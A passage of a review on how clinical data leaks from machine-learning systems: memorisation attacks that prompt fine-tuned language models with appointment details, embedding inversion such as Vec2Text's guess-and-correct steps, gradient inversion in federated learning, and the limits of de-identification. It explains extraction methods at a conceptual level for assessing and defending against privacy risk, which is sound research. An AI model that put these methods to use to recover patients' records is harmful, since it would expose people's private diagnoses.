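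KART stands for knowledge, anonymisation, resources and target. Nakamura and colleagues ask researchers to state all four for any attack: what the attacker already knows about the patient, what the hospital removed from the notes, what other data the attacker has, and what the attacker wants to find out. In their own test, the attacker's prior knowledge mattered most. When the attacker did not know the patients' names and had to get both name and disease from the model, the model produced only a few pairs, and none was correct.

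### Counting copied passages

Researchers usually test autoregressive models by counting how often they copy training text. In the standard exact-match test, they give the model the opening of a training passage and check whether its continuation contains a long run of tokens identical to the original. Li and colleagues used openings of 50 to 500 tokens, let the model generate up to 500 more, and counted a passage as memorised if 30 tokens in a row matched the original. Thirty tokens are roughly 20 words, which is long enough to make an accidental match unlikely in ordinary prose.

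The measure can miss a leak and can count harmless text as a leak. If a model wrote that the bus driver from section 1 "has been drinking heavily since her marriage ended", it would disclose her secret without matching her doctor's wording. A list of normal findings from a clinic's template would count as a match. Li and colleagues also used looser measures of similarity and found up to twice as many possible cases of memorisation.

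One test of clinical notes used Me-LLaMA, a medical model made by further training Meta's Llama 2 on medical papers and MIMIC notes. When given 50-token openings from MIMIC-III, Me-LLaMA reproduced at least 30 tokens in a row in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2. For runs of 50 tokens, the figures were 5.4% and 0.02%.

The 150-fold gap between Me-LLaMA and Llama 2 is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how much of the copied text was specific to one patient. Llama 2 had probably been trained on few notes in the style of a Boston hospital, so it had learned neither the patients' details nor the hospital's stock phrases. Me-LLaMA could match 30 tokens by reproducing a phrase that appears in thousands of notes. A better comparison would have used MIMIC notes kept out of Me-LLaMA's training. The Llama 2 version was also about half the size of Me-LLaMA, though size alone would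 hardly explain the gap.

The finding from section 1 that up to 87% of memorised content survives later fine-tuning comes from a different model, Meditron-7B, and from published clinical guidelines. The researchers listed every passage that the model reproduced before or after fine-tuning on medical exam questions. When they prompted the model with 500-token openings, 87% of the listed passages appeared both times. With 50-token openings, the overlap was 72%. It was lower for abstracts of medical papers, between 50% and 76%. The overlap slightly understates survival, because the list also includes passages that only the fine-tuned model reproduced. Of the guideline passages that the model could recite from a 500-token opening before fine-tuning, it could still recite about 93% afterwards. Patient notes may behave the same way, but this experiment did not test them.

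### Names and dates from Yale records

The same paper reports a test on notes that had not been de-identified. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and a medical version of it, each with eight billion weights, on the 10,000 Yale inpatient records mentioned in section 1. The task was to list diagnoses from a patient's history and laboratory results. Fine-tuning raised the share of new patients for whom Llama 3's first suggestion was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%, so a hospital might want to fine-tune a model this way.

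It also increased copying. The table gives the share of records for which each model reproduced at least 30 tokens in a row:

| Model | 50-token opening | 200-token opening | 500-token opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3, after | 2.3% | 17.3% | 28.2% |
| Medical version, before | 0.0% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Medical version, after | 4.6% | 22.3% | 30.5% |

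Before training on any of these records, the models matched 7% to 9% of them when given the first 500 tokens. Clinical records are repetitive, so a model can get a long match by continuing a list or copying a phrase from the opening. Only the increase after fine-tuning, about 21 percentage points, can come from training on these records, and some of that increase may come from learning Yale's usual wording.

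Li and colleagues also counted protected health information (PHI), the identifiable details that American privacy law covers. They ran detection software over 10,000 outputs from the fine-tuned Llama 3 and checked each item it found against the original record by hand. They confirmed 3,192 items, including 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

Of the 3,192 items, 901 were names and more than two-thirds were dates or ages, which are weaker evidence of recall than names. A patient's history often begins with the age, and a model that repeats an age from its prompt would pass a check against the record. The paper describes no step for excluding such repeats and gives no count for the model before fine-tuning, so some of the items may have come from the prompt or from a good guess. Names are harder to guess, but the paper's example is the name of a doctor who signed a report, so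 the 901 names are probably not all patients' names. Each item is also a single detail, and several can come from one patient.

The software also missed some details. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original record and found 30 more PHI items and 98 other sensitive details, including 19 mentions of alcohol, tobacco or drug use and 32 of a relative who had supplied the patient's history. Because they chose these outputs for that overlap, the rates don't apply to all 10,000 outputs.

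Stopping training early would have reduced the copying but not prevented it. Developers usually stop when the model's error on held-out patients begins to rise, because the model has then started to fit details of the training data that don't help with new patients. For the medical version of Llama 3, this error fell until the seventh pass over the data, but copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth. Measured with a 100-token opening, copying was 7.5% after seven passes and 11.6% after ten.

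### What an appointment reminder can unlock

An attacker who has the first 500 tokens of a note already has much of it, so Ronaghi and colleagues studied what a model discloses to someone with less. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, after the further training on identifiable family-practice notes described in section 1. The notes came from 192 practices in 44 states. The training took less than three days on four graphics processors, which a hospital system could manage.

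The researchers gave the model each level of knowledge about a patient described in section 1, from the public facts that an acquaintance might know to the opening of the latest note, and had it write a note of up to 1,000 tokens each time. Billing staff know the details on an appointment reminder, and anyone who opens the patient's post may know them too.

When the prompt contained only the public facts, runs of 30 or more tokens copied from the patient's own notes made up 4.8% of the average generated note. This share rose sharply when the prompt contained the appointment details, and reached 85.6% when the prompt also included the reason for the visit and the doctor's account of the complaint. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who count passages with at least one match rather than tokens in a generated note. With the appointment details, 95.9% of the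 generated notes contained at least one copied passage. Those notes drew on an average of 2.8 different notes from the patient's history, although the prompt described only the latest visit. The model joined pieces from different visits in 28.7% of the continuous copied passages.

To test whether the notes disclosed a diagnosis, the researchers chose six that can do serious harm: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV. They removed medicines that would give the diagnosis away from the prompts, and left out patients whose prompt already mentioned it. GPT-5 then judged whether each generated note attributed the diagnosis to the patient. The AUROC for training patients was:

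| What the prompt contains | Abortion | HIV | Average of six diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Public facts and name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Public facts, name and medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Appointment details and reason for visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| All of these and the account of the complaint | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

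Someone who gives the model only what an acquaintance would know learns almost nothing about the patient, and adding the patient's name helps little. Leakage rises sharply when the person adds the appointment details. Giving the model more of the note after that makes it copy more but does not make its diagnoses more accurate. Depression hardly leaked however much the person knew, with an AUROC of 0.58 from the appointment details, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

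GPT-5 made mistakes that would have exaggerated the leak. When a person labelled 300 of the generated notes without seeing GPT-5's answers, 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, mostly because it had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. The researchers then reviewed every positive verdict that rested only on symptoms and changed 82% of them to negative. The figures in the table include these corrections.

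### Patients the model never saw

To find out how much of this was recall, Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on the matched held-out patients described in section 1, 200 for each diagnosis. They had used propensity-score matching, which meant estimating from each patient's age, sex and number of notes how likely that patient was to belong to one group, then pairing patients with similar estimates.

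The AUROC from public facts was the same for training patients and held-out patients, and adding the name or medicines produced a gap of only about 0.02, so in these cases the model was guessing from general patterns. With the details from an appointment reminder, the average AUROC was 0.22 higher for training patients. The gap was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV, which puts the AUROC for held-out patients at about 0.62 for abortion and 0.50, or chance, for HIV.

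This is much stronger evidence of memorisation than the studies of coded records in the previous section provide. However, among patients with HIV, the training and held-out groups differed in sex by 0.43 standard deviations, which is a lot for matched groups, so part of the HIV gap could reflect the makeup of the groups. The abortion groups were well matched.

### Why 100% can mean 34%

When given the appointment details, the model was right every time it attributed HIV to a patient, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 100%. For abortion, the PPV was 98%. Both figures come from test groups in which about half the patients had the condition.

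As section 1 explained, an attack's PPV falls when the condition is rarer. Suppose an attack correctly flags 50% of the people who have a condition and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. In a group of 200 people, half of whom have the condition, it flags 50 people correctly and one wrongly, a PPV of 98%. In a group of 10,000, 1% of whom have the condition, it flags 50 people correctly and 99 wrongly, a PPV of 34%.

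The patient counts here are estimated from the published rates. Of the 200 training patients in the HIV test, about 90 had HIV. The generated notes contained a definite statement about HIV for only 62 of the 200. These statements were correct for 31 patients with HIV and 13 without it, but wrong for 18 patients who had HIV. The attack therefore exposed about a third of the patients with HIV. In the abortion test, it exposed 58 of about 100 patients who had had an abortion. The statements were wrong for six other patients who had had one and for one patient who had not.

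The AUROC leaves out patients for whom the model wrote nothing definite. Because the answers are yes or no, the AUROC is the average of the share of affected patients and the share of unaffected patients the model identified correctly. Counting the omitted patients as "no" lowers the AUROC from 0.82 to about 0.67 for HIV and from 0.91 to about 0.78 for abortion. The lower figures better reflect an attack on a patient chosen in advance, because the attacker can't control whether the model mentions the subject.

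Of the 26,948 patients in the full training data, about 267 (0.99%) had HIV, and the attack would expose about 91 of them. The number of patients it would falsely flag is uncertain. The test produced no false flags among roughly 110 unaffected patients, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to nearly 3%. At a rate of 1%, there would be about 267 false flags, and 25% of flagged patients would actually have HIV (the positive predictive value, or PPV). At 2.7%, the PPV would be 11%. Abortion was more common in the training data, at 7.7%, so a false-flag rate of 1% would still give a PPV of about 83%. The researchers restricted the training data to patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, so at an ordinary practice the conditions would be rarer and the PPV lower.

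These calculations are for an attacker who tries every patient. A jealous partner with one appointment reminder is targeting one person, perhaps with a reason for suspicion, so the starting probability of an abortion may be well above 1%. The false-flag rate may also be lower across the whole clinic than in the test group, where patients without an abortion were matched for age and sex with those who had one. Many of the clinic's patients are men, and the model would presumably seldom write about an abortion for them.

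Small numbers can also make leakage look worse than it is. When the model was given only public facts, its PPV for HIV was also 100%, but it had attributed HIV to just three patients and happened to be right. It did no better on training patients than on held-out ones.

### How much of the copying is boilerplate

Ronaghi and colleagues sorted the copied text using the rules for recognising boilerplate described in section 2. With the appointment details in the prompt, 36% of the copied tokens were template text. This rose to about 87.5% in the "review of systems", the part of a note where clinicians ask about symptoms throughout the body. The medical history and the account of the current complaint were mostly specific clinical text. In a sample of 200 passages, the rules mislabelled none of those they had marked as templates and six of the 100 they had marked as clinically revealing.

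The researchers also searched all the training notes for each copied passage and found that 45% of the passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% in the notes of over 8,000 patients. A test that counts every match as a leak would therefore exaggerate the harm considerably.

Discarding every passage that occurs more than once would miss some disclosures, though. "Major depressive disorder, single episode" is in many charts, but a model that writes it under the right patient's name has still disclosed that patient's diagnosis. Discarding repeated text would also miss passages that recur only within one patient's chart. Of the copied passages that were clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes, which suggests that copy-forward had helped the model memorise them.

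### Why the answers changed between 2021 and 2026

In both the old and new studies, prompting a model with little more than a patient's name revealed little. Lehman and colleagues prompted BERT with a name and learned nothing useful about the patient. Ronaghi and colleagues prompted a far larger model with a name and a few public facts, and training patients were barely more exposed than held-out ones. The large leak appeared only when the prompt contained the name, date of birth, visit date, clinician and practice together, a combination the 2021 studies never tried.

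Those details identified the patient more precisely, but they also changed the form of the prompt. In the family-practice notes, the appointment details come just before the reason for the visit, so a prompt at that level looked like the real start of a note. Prompts at the lower levels described the patient and then added "patient note:", which probably resembled nothing in the training data. Part of the jump may therefore come from the format rather than the extra information. An attacker would need to know the clinic's note layout, but anyone with access to the model could learn it by generating a few notes. Whether a name in the right format would be enough on its own is untested.

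The kind of model matters too. BERT learns to fill in missing words and produces text by filling in blanks, whereas an autoregressive model learns to continue a passage from its opening, which is also what an attacker asks it to do. Lehman and colleagues expected models like GPT-2 to leak more. Qwen3.5-9B is also about 80 times as large as the standard BERT, which has 110 million weights, and Li and colleagues found more copying in larger models. On clinical guidelines, a version of Meditron with 70 billion weights copied 30-token runs in 21.8% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the version with seven billion.

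The scarcity of names in MIMIC-III must play some part, since a model can't connect a condition to a name that rarely appears in its training data. But it was not the main obstacle, at least for BERT, which did no better when Lehman and colleagues put a name in every sentence.

The effect of duplication is harder to assess. The family practices' notes repeated much of their text, and the model read each note three times. MIMIC-III had more notes per patient (about 45, compared with 14 for the family practices), but the 2021 studies didn't measure how much of that text was pasted. More copying between notes may have made the newer model leak more, but the number of notes alone can't explain the change.

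Some of the leakage also came from how Ronaghi and colleagues trained their model. Its error on held-out patients was lowest after the first pass through the training data and rose during the second and third, yet they reported results after the third. A careful developer would have stopped earlier, though the Yale experiment suggests that this would have reduced the copying without eliminating it.

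The notes were also chosen to test the worst case. Every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the notes kept the patients' names, dates and clinicians. An attacker could use these details in prompts, and the model could learn to link them to a diagnosis. Many hospitals would remove them before training.

The tested model also had no further training to behave as a chatbot. Such training might make a model refuse to continue a patient's note, or make it more willing to answer a direct question about the patient. Ronaghi and colleagues raise both possibilities and leave them for future work.

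## Can clinical text be rebuilt from embeddings or training updates?

An attacker who obtains the numbers a model computed from a clinical note can often rebuild part of the note, and sometimes all of a short passage. Unlike the prompting attacks in the previous section, this does not require the model to have memorised the patient's notes, because the attacker works backwards from those numbers.

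### Embeddings in search indexes

A doctor who searches a chart for "drinks heavily" will miss a note that says "alcohol dependence" if the software only matches words. Newer search systems compare meanings by using an embedding model, which gives similar embeddings to passages with similar meanings. The system stores the passages' embeddings in a vector database, embeds the doctor's query with the same model and returns the passages with the closest embeddings. A chatbot that answers questions about a chart may use the same kind of search. A hospital that runs either tool holds embeddings of all the notes the tool covers.

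*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes how some organisations keep the text and send only the embeddings to an outside company that hosts the database. According to Elaasar and Lopes (2026) in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, many such systems rely on the assumption that an embedding keeps a text's meaning but discards its wording.

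Attacks on embeddings have recovered steadily more of the original text. In *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models*, Pan and colleagues (2020) inferred single facts, identifying the site of a patient's disease with about 75% accuracy from BERT's embeddings of medical descriptions. Other researchers recovered a sentence's words without their order, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), and later attacks generated whole sentences. When Morris and colleagues tried two of these earlier methods on 32-token passages, neither reproduced any passage exactly.

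### Guessing and correcting

Morris and colleagues' own method, Vec2Text, needs an embedding and the ability to run the embedding model on other texts. In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the text x̂ whose embedding is most similar to the stolen one:

x̂ = argmax over x of cos( φ(x), e )

Here e is the stolen embedding, φ is the embedding model, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Nobody can try every possible text, so the attacker trains models to search:

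1. Embed millions of ordinary passages, and train a model to turn each embedding back into its passage. Morris and colleagues used five million passages from Wikipedia.
2. Give this model the stolen embedding and take its output as a first guess.
3. Embed the guess and compare the result with the stolen embedding.
4. Give a second model the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and have it write a better guess.
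5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for up to 50 rounds.

In one example, the stolen embedding came from a sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birthday and birthplace, and its embedding had a similarity of 0.85 to the stolen one. By the fourth round, the guess matched the sentence exactly and the similarity was 1.00. Different texts almost never have the same embedding, so an attacker who reaches 1.00 can be confident that the text is right.

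Most of Vec2Text's exact recovery depends on the comparison in step 3. After 50 rounds, Vec2Text had recovered 52% of Wikipedia passages exactly, compared with 4% for a version that corrected its guesses without embedding them. Keeping several candidate guesses in each round raised Vec2Text's rate to 92%.

### Names and ages from clinical notes

Morris and colleagues then tested Vec2Text, which had been trained only on Wikipedia, on MIMIC-III notes. They used the copy in which Lehman and colleagues had inserted invented names, cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only those that contained a name. Vec2Text recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names, and it reproduced 26% of the shortened notes exactly. Without the correction rounds, it recovered 11% of full names and reproduced none of the shortened notes exactly.

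The inexact reconstructions were often close to the original. Vec2Text turned "Rhona Arntson", the invented name in a note about an infant on a ventilator, into "Rhona Arpson" and shuffled the abbreviations that followed. It was least accurate on specific medical terms, such as "hypoxic", and on details such as when a nurse stopped ventilation. An attacker may therefore learn whom a note is about more reliably than its exact contents.

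The 89% applies to very short passages that are known to contain a name. Exact recovery falls quickly with length. From an OpenAI model's embeddings, Vec2Text recovered 61% of web passages of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8% of passages that averaged 81 tokens. In the longer passages, the recovered and original words still overlapped by 84%, which could be enough to expose a diagnosis. Morris and colleagues did not test passages longer than 128 tokens, and many search systems embed longer ones.

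An attacker may not need to query the embedding model. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) used a substitute model that imitates the real one, and recovered 98% of ages and 99% of sexes from embeddings of MIMIC-III notes. In one case the attack reproduced a sentence about a 59-year-old man with heart disease, changing only "history" to "past". Clinical notes very often open with the patient's age and sex, so these details are probably among the easiest to recover, and the figures do not apply to the rest of the notes.

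Elaasar and Lopes tested Vec2Text on newer commercial embedding models in 2026. They used 800 health-related prompts of 60 to 80 characters, of the kind people ask a chatbot, and recovered 47% of them exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 32% from Mistral's model. They recovered 25% of general prompts from the OpenAI model. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may explain the higher rate for health prompts. These prompts are not clinical notes, but the test shows that text can still be recovered from newer embedding models. The attack used only five correction rounds, and training it on the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

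Specialist text can also be harder to attack. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks on systems that combine search with a language model, notes that general inversion methods often fail on healthcare and financial collections, and describes an attack designed for such fields. There is less evidence on coded records, because Tonekaboni and colleagues used only a simple classifier in their failed probe of EHRMamba2's embeddings.

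### Adding noise to embeddings

The simplest defence is to add random noise to each embedding before storing it. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a scale of 0.01 made search results only about 2% worse, and cut the quality of Vec2Text's reconstructions to 13% of its original level. Noise ten times as large made the embeddings useless for search. They warned that an attacker who trained on noisy embeddings might reconstruct the text better, and that even a poor reconstruction can reveal a patient's clinical area or treatment.

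Two years later, *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) described an attack that still worked with noise of 0.01. A language model proposes the next words of a guess, and the attack keeps the proposals that bring the guess's embedding closest to the stolen one. It needs no training for each new embedding model. The output is clumsy, but the reconstruction of a colleague's email of congratulations on a promotion still contained the promotion and the new job title in a jumble of words. GPT-4 judged that more than 80% of the reconstructed emails leaked some information about the original. Any information counted, which is a low bar, but a clinical note could leak a psychiatric diagnosis.

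Adding more noise to embeddings gives more protection but destroys more of the text's meaning. In a case study on MIMIC-III notes, *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) compared two standard ways of adding noise with one designed to protect chosen details, such as age. In one example with strong noise, all three hid the patient's age, but the standard methods preserved 11% of the original meaning while the targeted method preserved 62%. In another example with weaker noise, only the targeted method hid the sensitive detail. Each example is a single sentence, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it.

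Multiplying every embedding by a secret number doesn't protect the text. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can remove the number by rescaling each embedding to a standard length. Morris and colleagues conclude that organisations should protect embeddings as strictly as the text they came from.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together while each keeps its own records. In each round, a central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital uses its own records to compute an update to the model's weights, and the server combines these updates into a new model. In the simplest version, FedSGD, a hospital sends the gradient from one batch of records, which is how much the model's error would change with a small change in each weight. In FedAvg, a hospital trains on its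 own data for a while and sends back the new weights.

Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg and the neighbouring health authority, Region Halland, piloted this approach to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The pilot used no real patient data, according to *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023), a presentation by the Swedish privacy authority, IMY. After a review, IMY concluded that a hospital's weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, though not easily. The partners did not extend the project, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025).

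### Why an update reveals its batch

A gradient contains a trace of the records that produced it. Take a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant called the bias. For one patient, the gradient for each weight is that patient's input multiplied by an error signal δ, and the gradient for the bias is δ alone. Dividing one by the other gives the input:

x = (gradient of the weights) / (gradient of the bias)

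Suppose a patient's record is (0.61, 1, 0), meaning age 61 divided by 100, diabetes and no HIV, and that δ is 0.2. The hospital sends (0.122, 0.2, 0) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. The server divides the weight values by the bias value and recovers the complete record, (0.61, 1, 0).

If the batch also includes a second patient with the record (0.30, 0, 1) and an error signal of 0.3, the hospital adds the two gradients and sends (0.212, 0.2, 0.3) and 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives (0.424, 0.4, 0.6), which matches neither patient. But a real network has many neurons, each of which mixes the two patients in different proportions, so an attacker may be able to separate them. Larger batches are harder to separate because they contain more records, while the number of weights stays the same.

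A language model looks up each token in a table of embeddings. *Learning to Invert* (2022) explains that the gradient of this table can show exactly which tokens were in the training text. The attacker then has to put the tokens in order, which is easier for one short sentence than for a mixture of long reports.

Many attacks start with a made-up record, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the record until its gradient matches the real one. *DAGER* (2024) instead tests whether each candidate token is consistent with the gradients of the model's attention layers. It recovered whole batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly, and the server only had to observe the updates.

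DAGER stops working when the number of tokens in a batch approaches the length of the model's internal embeddings, because nearly every token then looks consistent with the gradient. In the smallest version of GPT-2 that length is 768, so 24 passages of 32 tokens would reach the limit, as would one discharge summary of a page or two. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that works beyond the limit. It also lets one participant recover other participants' sentences from the combined update, without seeing their individual updates. Every sentence the attack marked as an exact recovery was correct, though it may have missed others.

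### Radiology reports, discharge summaries and tables

Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026) tested reconstruction on clinical text in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*. They split discharge summaries and radiology reports among six simulated hospitals, which trained a small language model with 13.4 million weights on passages of 32 tokens. The attacker controlled the server and added a layer that sorts tokens into 1,000 bins. If only one token falls into a bin, the division above recovers its embedding, and the attacker looks up the matching word. If several tokens fall into the same bin, the result is a blend of their embeddings.

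With the GPT-2 tokenizer, the attack recovered 64.7% of discharge-summary passages exactly from batches of 64, 46.4% from batches of 128 and 27.3% from batches of 256. For chest X-ray reports, the rates ranged from about 75% in the smallest batches to 29% in the largest. A report typically fills between five and 40 passages, so a batch of 64 passages contains the text of only about two to 13 reports.

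These percentages could overstate how much of a patient's private information would leak. When tokens collide in a bin, the blend usually decodes to a common word, so specific clinical terms disappear first and stock phrases survive. The researchers found about 75% of the clinical terms from the original reports somewhere in the reconstructed text, but they did not check whether each term was attached to the right patient.

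The trend with batch size is more reliable than the exact rates. In a July 2026 preprint, Parampottupadam and colleagues reported 42.1% for the discharge summaries in batches of 64, and noted that repeating the experiment gave 64.7%. The published article uses the higher figure and reverses the preprint's finding that a tokenizer designed for radiology leaks more.

For coded records, the closest evidence comes from tables. Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *TabLeak*, matched gradients from many random starting points and combined the results. They treated an entry as trustworthy when the separate attempts agreed on it, which matters because a wrong row in a table looks as plausible as a right one. These are their results on census records, with the attacker knowing the outcome that the model was learning to predict:

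| Records in the batch | Entries recovered | Entries right by random guessing | Categorical entries right, in the quarter with most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 54% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 79% | 58% | 99.1% |
| 128 | 71% | 61% | 94.3% |

Vero and colleagues tested an attack on four datasets, one of which held health data. Across all four, it recovered between 71% and 85% of entries from batches of 32 records. With 128 records, it beat guessing by only about 10 percentage points overall, but the attacker could still pick out a subset of entries that were nearly all correct. Categories such as sex or a test result were easier to recover than continuous values such as age. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on tables that recovers exact records from large batches and can certify that each one is correct.

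Neither experiment reconstructed a long sequence of dated codes like those used to train EHR foundation models. These sequences are more like text than like a table row, because they are long and their order matters.

### Laboratory conditions and hospital practice

Parampottupadam and colleagues describe their figures as a worst case, in which the simulated hospitals used no protection and accepted a model that the server had altered. The layer the server added made the model about 1.4% larger, so a hospital could detect it by counting the weights or comparing the model with a published fingerprint. The researchers expect recovery to fall if hospitals use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

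Valadi and colleagues studied attacks in which the server only observes training and adjusts a made-up input until its gradient matches the observed one. They found that these attacks were unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned models, even when the batch contained one image. They did not test attacks that calculate the input directly, and they leave open whether their finding applies to other kinds of data. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) used direct calculation and recovered 94% to 100% of batches of up to 128 images from an honestly trained network. A hospital therefore can't rely on Valadi and colleagues' finding to rule out other kinds of attack.

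Text attacks may be underestimated for a similar reason. *TIGER* (2026) points out that some are sensitive to small numerical changes, so their failure in realistic conditions may reflect a weak attack rather than a safe update.

Ordinary training choices make attacks harder but not impossible. Vero and colleagues' attack recovered 79% of entries after the first pass through the data and 65% after the fifteenth, but a server can attack early. When a client trained on 32 records for ten passes before sending its weights, the attack still recovered about 73% of entries, compared with 58% for guessing.

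Noise looked promising in their test, where a moderate amount reduced recovery from batches of 32 to 58%, the same as guessing, while the model's accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.4%. Smaller batches needed more noise. Differential privacy also requires a limit on each update's size, which the test didn't include, so the noise gives no guarantee against a better attack. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* used differential privacy for chest X-rays, and the reconstructed images showed nothing recognisable. A classifier trying to identify the patients' sex from them did no better than chance. That experiment used images, and Parampottupadam and colleagues tested no defences, so neither shows how much noise clinical text would need.

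### How the demands compare with prompting

Rebuilding clinical text from embeddings or training updates requires no facts about the patient, but hospitals don't normally publish either. An attacker can prompt a published model without breaking into anything, though the large leaks that Ronaghi and colleagues found required knowing the details on an appointment reminder.

| Attack | What the attacker must obtain | What the attacker must know about the patient | Whose text is at risk |
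|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Access to the trained model | Name, date of birth and visit details | Patients whose notes the model memorised |
| Embedding inversion | Stored embeddings, and the embedding model or an imitation of it | Nothing | Anyone whose notes are in the index |
| Inversion of an update, by observing | A hospital's update and the current model | Nothing | Patients in that batch |
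| Inversion of an update, by altering the model | Control of the server | Nothing | Patients in that batch |

An outsider could get embeddings by breaking into a vector database, and an employee of the company that hosts it might already have access. Training updates mostly pass between organisations that have agreed to work together, so the likely attacker is the server's operator, another participant or someone who has broken into one of their systems. Fewer people could reach embeddings or updates than could download a published model, but a thief who copies a whole index can try to rebuild the text behind every embedding in it. The attack by Zhang and colleagues took about 30 seconds per email on one graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 passages would take about 35 days, or less with more processors.

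Stopping training early or removing repeated text can reduce memorisation but would not protect the index, because the embeddings hold information from the notes themselves. A hospital could expose its notes even if it embedded them with a model that had never seen a patient record.

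## Does removing names and other identifiers prevent leakage?

Removing identifiers makes it much harder to attach a leaked diagnosis to a named person. But the software that removes them always misses some, and a model can still memorise the rest of the record. American hospitals rely heavily on de-identification because HIPAA stops applying to health information once it counts as de-identified. A hospital can then share it or train a model on it without asking the patients.

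### The two routes under HIPAA

Under the first method, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. They include names, addresses, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, every part of a date except the year, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. It may leave in the names of doctors and other staff (Network for Public Health Law, 2020).

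Under the second method, Expert Determination, a specialist certifies that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is very small. The specialist can leave in some dates or locations if the risk remains very small. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

Safe Harbor would leave the bus driver's clinical note from section 1 unchanged, because the details it gives about her age, job, illnesses, drinking, divorce and living arrangements are not on the list of identifiers to remove. Her colleagues might recognise her from it at once. The condition about actual knowledge adds little protection, because HHS does not expect a hospital to assume that every recipient has the skills of the researchers who publish re-identification studies.

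### How software removes identifiers

A hospital can delete the column of names from a structured record, but in notes, software has to find the identifiers first. *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (2020) describes software that combines three methods. It looks up the names of patients and doctors in the hospital's database, finds dates and other items with a regular format by matching patterns, and uses a language-processing model to find names that are not in any database, such as those of a patient's children.

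Stanford's system, TiDE, then replaces the names it has found with invented ones. If it misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell that name from the false ones around it. The replacements need to be consistent, because a patient who is Mrs Novak in one note and Mrs Reyes in the next looks like two people to a researcher. According to *TIDE 2.0* (2026), few freely available tools produce replacements that are both realistic and consistent across a patient's notes.

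Hospitals can also use a general language model, with a prompt that asks it to return the note with every identifier masked.

### What a 1% miss rate means

Three recent studies measured how many identifiers de-identification tools find. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) also used referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital.

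| Test | Tool | Identifiers found | Removals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambare and colleagues | BERT, trained for the task | 99% | 99% |
| Zambare and colleagues | Llama 3.3, prompted | 97% | 75% |
| Aghakasiri and colleagues, Alberta letters | Llama 3.3, prompted | 99% | 75% |
| Aghakasiri and colleagues, Alberta letters | ClinicalBERT, trained on other notes | 93% | 20% |
| Palacios and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 96% | 88% |
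| Palacios and colleagues | TiDE | 76% | 80% |

The 99% for BERT is probably too high. The MIMIC-III notes no longer contain real identifiers, so the researchers filled the gaps with ones generated by a program, and BERT had trained on identifiers from the same program. The Texas notes still had their real identifiers. TiDE's result is probably too low, because it ran without the list of patients' names that it normally uses. On 49 notes from another department of the same hospital, TiDE found about 97% of identifiers with or without the list.

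A tool that removes identifiers well at one hospital can miss many at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one collection of notes found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while simple dictionary tools found 97%.

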